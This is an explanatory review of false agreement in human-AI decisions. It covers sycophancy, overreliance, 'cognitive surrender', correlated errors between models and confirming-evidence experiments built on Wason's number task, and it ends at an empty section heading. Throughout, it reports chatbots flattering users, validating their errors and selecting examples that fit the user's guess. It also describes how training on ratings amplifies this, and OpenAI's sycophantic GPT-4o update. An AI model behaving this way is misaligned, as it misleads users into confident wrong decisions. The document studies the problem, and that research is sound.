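# False Agreement and Unexamined Premises in Human-AI Decisions, and Methods That Slow Acceptance

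## What false agreement between a person and an AI is

False agreement occurs when the parties to a decision appear to agree but nobody has tested the reasons, premises or meanings behind the agreement. It can arise between people, or between a person and an AI chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Many people now consult chatbots about money, health, study and work.

In an invented example, a manager at a small firm that sells reading software to schools plans a product launch with a chatbot. They settle on September, when the school year starts, and the chatbot writes a schedule and a budget. The plan assumes that schools buy software at the start of the school year. Neither the manager nor the chatbot mentions this assumption, and it is false. Her customers commit their money in April, so a September launch will reach them seven months before they can buy.

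The conversation could have arrived at September in three ways.

- **The AI adapts to the person.** The manager writes that she is leaning towards September, and the chatbot supplies reasons for September. Had she written March, it would have supplied reasons for March. The usual word for this is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants.
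- **The person adopts the AI's answer.** She has no date in mind, asks for one, and copies the reply into her plan. There is no flattery here. The answer is wrong and she does not check it.
- **Both use the same words with different meanings.** She uses "launch" for the day the firm starts selling. The chatbot's schedule treats it as the day pupils first open the software, and for that September is a sensible choice.

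One conversation can combine all three, but they need different remedies. A less sycophantic model would not help a manager who copies whatever she receives, and someone carefully checking the September date might well approve it if they read "launch" in the chatbot's sense. The account of double meanings also has less support than the other two. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues on conceptual grounds, without an experiment, that words such as "happy" differ in meaning from person to person even where a nominal definition exists, and that people tend to mistake being confirmed for being correct.

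### Premises, reliance and friction

A premise is a claim about goals, facts or standards of evidence that a decision relies on, whether or not anyone has stated it. The launch plan relies on all three kinds: that the firm wants sales this year (a goal), that schools buy in September (a fact), and perhaps that the word of two friendly head teachers is enough evidence (a standard of evidence). In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for claims that someone has made explicit and given a status such as "contested" or "committed". The wider sense suits false agreement better because the launch fails because of a premise that nobody wrote down.

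Most premises do not matter much. A premise is load-bearing if supposing it false changes what should be done. If teachers turn out to prefer letters to e-mail, the firm rewrites its announcement and keeps its date, but if schools turn out to buy in April, it has to abandon the date.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI suggestion, especially when the person would have decided better alone. It overlaps with false agreement, but the two are different. If the schools had happened to buy in September, the manager would have made a good decision on an untested premise, which is false agreement without overreliance. False agreement depends on how the parties reached the decision, so a lucky outcome does not remove it.

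Common ground is the set of beliefs that the parties to a conversation share and assume they share. When the manager and the chatbot use "launch" for different days, she mistakes her meaning of the word for common ground.

Friction is anything deliberately added to an interaction to slow acceptance and prompt a second look. Designers usually try to remove it, but *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argues for sometimes adding it. The paper's examples include waiting periods before a purchase, the notice under ChatGPT's input box encouraging users to verify what they read, and a prompt on the social network X to read before posting. It distinguishes friction that restrains an impulse from friction that interrupts a habit, but does not measure how well either works. Cognitive forcing functions, such as requiring people to answer before they see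 the AI's suggestion, are one type of friction.

### False consensus and echo chambers

False agreement is also called false consensus, which is easily confused with the false consensus effect, an older finding in psychology. In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. Students who said yes guessed on average that 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused guessed 33%. The effect has held up. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that a 1985 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 115 tests from many studies, found an effect of moderate size.

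Those students misjudged how common their own choice was. That mistake requires no conversation or joint decision, whereas false agreement is a relation between the parties to one decision and can exist even when both know accurately what everybody else thinks. But the effect can contribute to false agreement. A manager who would buy software in September if she ran a school may assume that most head teachers would too, and build that assumption into her plan.

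False agreement with an AI also differs from an echo chamber, in which many people hear their own opinions back from one another and risk mistaking the group's view for everyone's. A sycophantic chatbot can echo a single person. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, describe the worry as one about an "individualized source of confirmatory feedback", although in their experiment measurably sycophantic advice still drew the decisions of opposite-leaning people closer together. Two managers in the same firm, one favoring September and the other March, could each get a page of supporting reasons from the same chatbot without any group opinion forming. False agreement also differs from groupthink, in which members of a close group hold back their doubts for the sake of harmony.

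### What an agreeing answer is worth as evidence

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to say how much a chatbot's agreement should count. In its odds form the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the manager starts with even odds (1:1) that schools buy in September. A head teacher tells her they do, and she judges she would be three times as likely to hear this if it were true as if it were false. Her odds become 3:1, a probability of 75%.

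Now the chatbot endorses September as well. If it would have endorsed any month she named, its endorsement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and her odds should stay at 3:1. If she instead treats the chatbot as a second independent witness, as good as the head teacher, she multiplies by 3 again and reaches 9:1, or 90%, even though the endorsement gave her no new information. Real systems probably fall between these extremes. A chatbot that endorses true claims 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5, which would take her to 4.5:1, or about 82%. Sycophantic agreement can therefore carry some information, but it is a mistake to give it more weight than its ratio justifies.

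All of this can happen without the chatbot saying anything false, because it may list only true reasons for September and leave out the reasons for April. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of the data people see, and describes the result as a "false sense of verification".

### Why training can reward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to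 agree with users.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters favour answers that match the user's views. A language model labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model then used those labels to predict which answer the human rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The same raters also favoured truthful answers.

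A small leaning can grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with an idealised version of the procedure, in which the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage of training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Suppose the earlier model agrees with a user's error half the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of agreement then multiply by $e$, about 2.7, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 73%. When $\beta$ is small, this share rises if agreeing answers score higher on average and falls if corrections do. When $\beta$ is large, a few agreeing answers with very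 high scores can raise the share even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user had signalled a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the prompts where corrections scored higher.

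Some agreement is deserved, which complicates the claim that human raters cause sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement before counting agreement against a model. In three collections of human ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. The collections differed most where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Raters in one favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in another favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. The study also found a cause unrelated to raters, since placing a matching profile of the user directly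 before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Human ratings are therefore a cause of sycophancy, but an inconsistent one whose effect depends on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

The best-known public example is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began fully restoring the earlier version on Monday.

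The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and its account does not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

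Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update appeared to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call". The decision depended on the premise that a model people like in a short trial serves them well.

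### How people and AI do together

It is hard to tell from single episodes whether any of this harms decisions overall. The broadest evidence from before chatbots dominated the research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations had an estimated gain of 0.19 over the better of the two alone, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

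The same researchers have since updated their analysis for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results, and the run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

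These losses don't measure overreliance, because people also lose accuracy when they reject correct advice. One experiment covered by the 2024 analysis asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Accepting every suggestion would have given participants a score of 73%, so they must have overruled more correct answers than wrong ones. In a bird-identification task of the same design, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

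Practice may help with that judgement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies behind the 2024 figures, found tentative evidence that people and AI did better together when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. Friction that only made people reject more suggestions would have lowered the scores on the hotel reviews. To raise them, it would have had to help participants tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

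## Accepting AI answers without checking them: the reasoning-test experiments

An ordinary chatbot often gives wrong answers to questions that people also find hard, which makes it difficult to tell how much of a person's error came from the chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by choosing at random when a chatbot would be wrong. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. They preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

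Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Over half of the 142 online volunteers surveyed in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016) said they had already seen at least one of the original items, so Shaw and Nave used reworded versions.

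Participants could consult or ignore a GPT-4o chatbot shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

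The 79.8% acceptance rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the faulty answer anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure, although it includes puzzles on which people didn't open the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those, the whole 14.3-point drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people did open it, where accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points. On that assumption, for every 100 faulty answers people looked at, they accepted about 80 and got about 27 fewer puzzles right than they would have without the chatbot.

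People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Those who encountered more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow faulty answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

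### Cognitive surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a particular task but still reasons about the result. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person remains in charge of the problem. In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person mistakes it for their own.

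The distinction between surrender and offloading concerns how people think, but the experiments recorded only answers. Shaw and Nave counted a trial as surrender if the person consulted a faulty chatbot and accepted its answer, and as offloading if the person overruled it and was right. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having surrendered, despite having thought about the problem. This case is closer to false agreement than to abdication, since both reached the same wrong answer and neither tested it. The 73.2% figure therefore measures how often people accepted faulty answers much more reliably than it measures how often they stopped thinking.

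### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom worked against a 30-second countdown. All of them could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the countdown lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice, the countdown lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, these users scored higher even with the countdown than people without a countdown who rarely or never opened the chatbot (51.5%).

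People followed faulty answers about as often with the countdown (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But the countdown seems to have made them worse at finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure overruled a faulty chatbot and got the puzzle right only 6.2% of the time.

The third experiment tested payment and feedback as a remedy on 450 people recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither. Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected faulty AI answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also raised how often people followed correct ones, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so participants had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

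| | Solved without AI | Solved, AI right | Solved, AI wrong | Faulty answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

The improvement is real, but it is easy to overrate because payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot. Relative to that baseline, a faulty chatbot lowered performance by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group. The baseline in this experiment was only one puzzle per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 may not mean much, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm.

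The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Participants also learned from the feedback that this chatbot was often wrong, which people seldom discover in time outside a laboratory. The manager planning a September launch would find out months later, when the schools failed to buy.

### When deferring beats checking

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best policy. Their data give this some support. If the chatbot was right on half of the puzzles, people with access to it in the first experiment solved about 51% overall, against 46% for people without it. But in the third experiment the paid group gained nothing from the chatbot, solving 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it.

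A short calculation shows when deferring is the better policy. Suppose that the AI is right with probability $a$. Someone who always defers is then right with probability $a$. Someone who checks turns a share $c$ of the AI's wrong answers into right ones, but also wrongly rejects a share $s$ of its right answers, and ends up with

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)c$$

This is larger than $a$ when

$$a < \frac{c}{c+s}$$

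In the first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of faulty answers and 7.3% of correct ones. People who check this badly would do better to defer to any AI that is right more than about 73% of the time (0.202 / 0.275). This calculation counts every rejection of a faulty answer as a correction, which slightly overstates the benefit of checking. With payment and feedback, the rejection rates were 42.3% and 7.8%, which raises the threshold to about 84%. Many chatbots are more reliable than that on many kinds of question, so the argument for deferring is serious.

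The case for accepting AI answers unchecked is weaker when a good check takes little effort. Adding up the prices of the bat and the ball takes seconds and exposes the error. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a check corrects 90% of its errors but spoils 1% of its right answers. Checking then raises accuracy from 95% to about 98.6%. If a mistake costs $10,000, the check is worth about $355, and the manager could make a few phone calls to find out when schools buy.

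Deferring sensibly also requires some idea of how reliable the AI is on the question. The participants in the first experiment apparently had little idea, since their confidence hardly changed with the number of faulty answers. Shaw similarly told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that calibration is the key issue. He advised people who want to protect their own skills or critical thinking to form an answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. His experiments with Nave did not test that advice.

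### Fewer admissions of not knowing

A person who doubts both their own answer and the chatbot's can decline to answer, but Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people did so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this as their main outcome in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose these questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Newer models were right more often on most of the questions.

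In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank. People who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication with stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the researchers displayed the AI's answer automatically and the figures were 35% and 1%, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask.

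The extra answers people gave with AI were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI must therefore have led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to some they would have left blank. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence when no money was at stake was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it.

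Three of the experiments also included stakes for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the experiment that repeated these terms before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, while people without AI declined 41% and got 27% right. At those rates, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about half a cent. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but found no evidence that it did. Stakes increased declining slightly or not at all, with or without AI.

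The researchers argue that this was not sensible delegation because the AI was almost always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Under these payments, it makes sense to answer whenever one thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong, so people who are 75% confident should answer. The participants' mistake was being so confident in a source whose record on such questions they had never seen. The experiments do not show what happens with an AI that is usually right, where leaving fewer questions blank would often be an improvement.

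In joint decisions, "I don't know" is useful because it marks a premise that somebody still has to check. If the manager had written "I don't know when schools buy" in her plan, a colleague might have found out. A confident date from a chatbot gives colleagues no sign that the question is still open.

### Agreement between AIs as a sign of truth

One way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask another chatbot. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed people doing roughly this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On part of the quiz, each human team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

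The teams treated agreement between the AIs as a strong signal. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched 45% of the time, even where one of the two was right. This mostly helped them. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, better than either AI was likely to do alone. Teams that started with a right answer abandoned it for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. The teams were experts who had committed to an answer before seeing any advice, unlike most of Shaw and Nave's participants.

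The figures are less informative about how often agreement misleads. One author coded video recordings of the games and found that teams followed AI agreement in about 55% of the revisions analysed, and that all the revisions that followed it ended in a right answer. But the analysis covered only questions that the team or at least one AI initially answered correctly, so it excluded cases where everyone was wrong. Gor and colleagues also write that teams gave up right answers more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one, but their detailed breakdown shows a rate of zero when the AIs agreed.

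Agreement between an AI and the team itself was more clearly dangerous. The sample was small, with 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other offered the right one. The teams missed the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 3.9% of all cases in which they had started wrong and an AI could have helped.

Whether agreement between AIs deserves this trust depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

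$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the manager asks two chatbots about when schools buy, and each accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If she starts at even odds that a claim is true, one endorsement multiplies her odds by 9 and raises her probability to 90%. If the chatbots err independently, they jointly accept only 1% of false claims, and a second endorsement raises her probability to about 99%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in models' text answers. At that correlation, the two chatbots jointly accept 3.25% of false claims. If their errors on true claims are equally correlated, the second endorsement multiplies her odds by less than 3, instead of by 9, and raises her probability to about 96%. If they share every error, the second endorsement leaves her at 90%.

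Studies on other material often find a good deal of overlap:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give one third. More accurate models shared more of their errors.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.
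- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Asking the same model the same question again is a poor substitute for a second opinion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that consistency predicted correctness only weakly across repeated answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

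Choosing a second chatbot from a different company seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family. For the launch date, the manager would do better to look at when her existing customers placed their orders, because those records do not depend on what either chatbot learned about the school year.

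## Confirming examples that carry no new evidence: the number-rule experiment

Past orders would help the manager because nobody picked them to support her belief about September. If she instead asks a chatbot for examples of schools that buy software in September, it may find several real ones, but she still won't know whether such schools are common, because she asked only for schools that fit her belief. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since 1960 with a puzzle about three numbers.

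### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, which they were to discover by writing down other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted and asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

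Six students announced the right rule on their first try. Most of the others first announced a narrower rule. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard "yes" each time, and announced that each number was two more than the last. When Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She reached the right rule on her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes.

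Her first four sets could not have exposed her mistake, because any numbers that go up by two also go up. She needed a set that broke her rule and still fitted Wason's, such as 2-4-7. Trying 6-4-2 would not have helped, because it breaks both rules and the answer would have been "no" whichever rule was right. The six students whose first announcement was correct had tried 8.0 sets on average before making it, compared with 3.7 for those whose first announcement was wrong. They had also tried far more sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down.

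### When looking for confirming cases makes sense

Psychologists came to treat the puzzle as a demonstration of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support and avoid refutation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this too harsh. They described the students as using a positive test strategy, testing a belief on cases where one expects it to hold. Such tests can refute a belief, but they may never do so, depending on how the belief relates to the truth.

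One of their examples is a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise its products. If any visual medium works, every commercial will succeed and the manufacturer will never discover that magazines would have worked too. Wason's students were in the same position, because their guess covered only part of what the true rule allowed. But if only prime-time television works, the belief is too broad, and the manufacturer will find this out by running more commercials, because those outside prime time will fail.

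Positive tests are also efficient when the thing in question is rare. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have it. Examining someone the theory picks out has a 40% chance of turning up a mistake. Examining someone it passes over has a chance of only 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%. In general, if the theory and the truth each cover a share $p$ of all cases, then

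$$\frac{\text{chance that a positive test refutes}}{\text{chance that a negative test refutes}} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

so positive tests do better whenever $p$ is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that this is the usual situation outside the laboratory. They also separate two things that people mean by seeking disconfirmation. One is to test cases where the belief predicts a "no", and the other is to test the cases most likely to prove it wrong. In Wason's puzzle these come to the same thing, but in the town with the disease they are opposites.

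### An AI that draws examples from the user's guess

Wason's students chose their own tests, and he answered them truthfully. A chatbot may instead choose the examples itself, possibly after the user has said what they believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University work out how this affects a user who reasons perfectly.

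The user has seen initial data $d_0$ and gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She states one hypothesis, $h^*$, and the AI replies with a new example, $d_1$. An unbiased AI would ignore $h^*$ and draw the example from the world. As such examples accumulated, her belief would settle on whichever hypothesis best predicted them. A sycophantic AI draws $d_1$ from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution of examples expected if $h^*$ were true. The user does not know this, so she updates her beliefs as if $d_1$ came from the world.

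Now take many users with the same beliefs, each stating a hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it. Their average belief in $h$ after one example is

$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)$$

The fraction is a user's belief in $h$ after seeing $d_1$, by Bayes' rule. The last sum is how often the AI produces $d_1$ across all users. That sum equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel and leave $\sum_{d_1} p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)$. The probabilities of all examples under $h$ add up to 1, so the result is $p(h \mid d_0)$, the users' belief in $h$ before seeing $d_1$.

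Numbers make this less mysterious. Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6 a user considers two rules. She gives A, "even numbers rising by 2", a probability of 0.6 and B, "any even numbers", a probability of 0.4. Rule A always yields a triple rising by 2, and B yields one a tenth of the time. She states A, and the AI offers 8-10-12. Her belief in A becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.60}{0.64} \approx 0.94$$

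A second example of the same kind would take her above 0.99.

Of 1,000 such users, 600 state A, and all of them see a triple rising by 2. The other 400 state B, and the AI draws from B for them, so 40 see a triple rising by 2 and 360 see something else, such as 10-4-28. In total, 640 users assign A a probability of 0.9375, and 360 have ruled it out. The average probability of A across all 1,000 users is 0.64 × 0.9375 = 0.6.

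Both results hold because they describe different people. Everyone who states A becomes more confident in A, while most of those who state B abandon A. The gains and losses in confidence cancel exactly, because users saw triples rising by 2 as often as they expected. Before asking, each user would have put the chance of seeing one at 0.64, and 640 of the 1,000 did.

Which rule is true never enters the calculation. With an unbiased AI it does:

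| Source of the example | Average belief in A if A is true | Average belief in A if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| The user's stated rule | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If B is true, the sycophantic AI has made 640 people nearly certain of a false rule, when before they had mildly favoured it or had just named the true one. None of them reasoned badly, but they were mistaken about where the example came from. A user who knew that the AI would illustrate whatever she typed should give the example a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 0.6.

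The average stays the same only if users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. People may well state the rule they think is more likely. If they did, all 1,000 would state A, and the average belief in A would rise to 0.94 without any new evidence. The model also assumes only a mild bias in the AI, which picks typical examples of the stated rule. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a simulation of long conversations, the chatbot picks whatever will most strengthen the user's stated belief.

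### The experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people recruited online. Each played a version of Wason's game in a chat with GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The AI then presented a second triple and later a third, and participants stated and rated a guess after each. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants did not test triples of their own, so any selection of evidence was done by the AI.

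The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot that differed only in their instructions. They scored a final guess as correct only if it required even numbers and nothing else, so "even numbers in increasing order" counted as wrong.

| Version | How the AI chose its triples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
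| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule and break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but orders to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Average confidence rose between the first and last guess by 9.5 points with the confirming version and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and by 56.8 with the random one. Even among people who had the confirming version and never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points.

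The default chatbot therefore did about as badly as one instructed to confirm. Batista and Griffiths also report that the two had equivalent discovery rates, but their test counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when the rates are 8.4% and 5.9%. The stronger evidence is the gap of 23.6 points between the default and random versions, which is far too large to be due to chance.

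The experiment does not show why the default version behaved this way. Training on human ratings is one possible cause, and Batista and Griffiths also suggest that a model may take a stated guess as a request to verify it. Or language models may favour confirming examples even with no user to please. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 models play Wason's game as the guesser, and every one proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. Some more recent models do this less. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) used a similar game with words instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates, for example, and have to discover that the rule is "animals". GPT-5.2-Chat chose confirming tests only 27% of the time and solved 75% of the games, the best result of 12 models. A model can evidently look for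 counterexamples to its own guess, but the game did not test whether it offers them to a user who has just stated a guess.

### Contradiction and independent evidence

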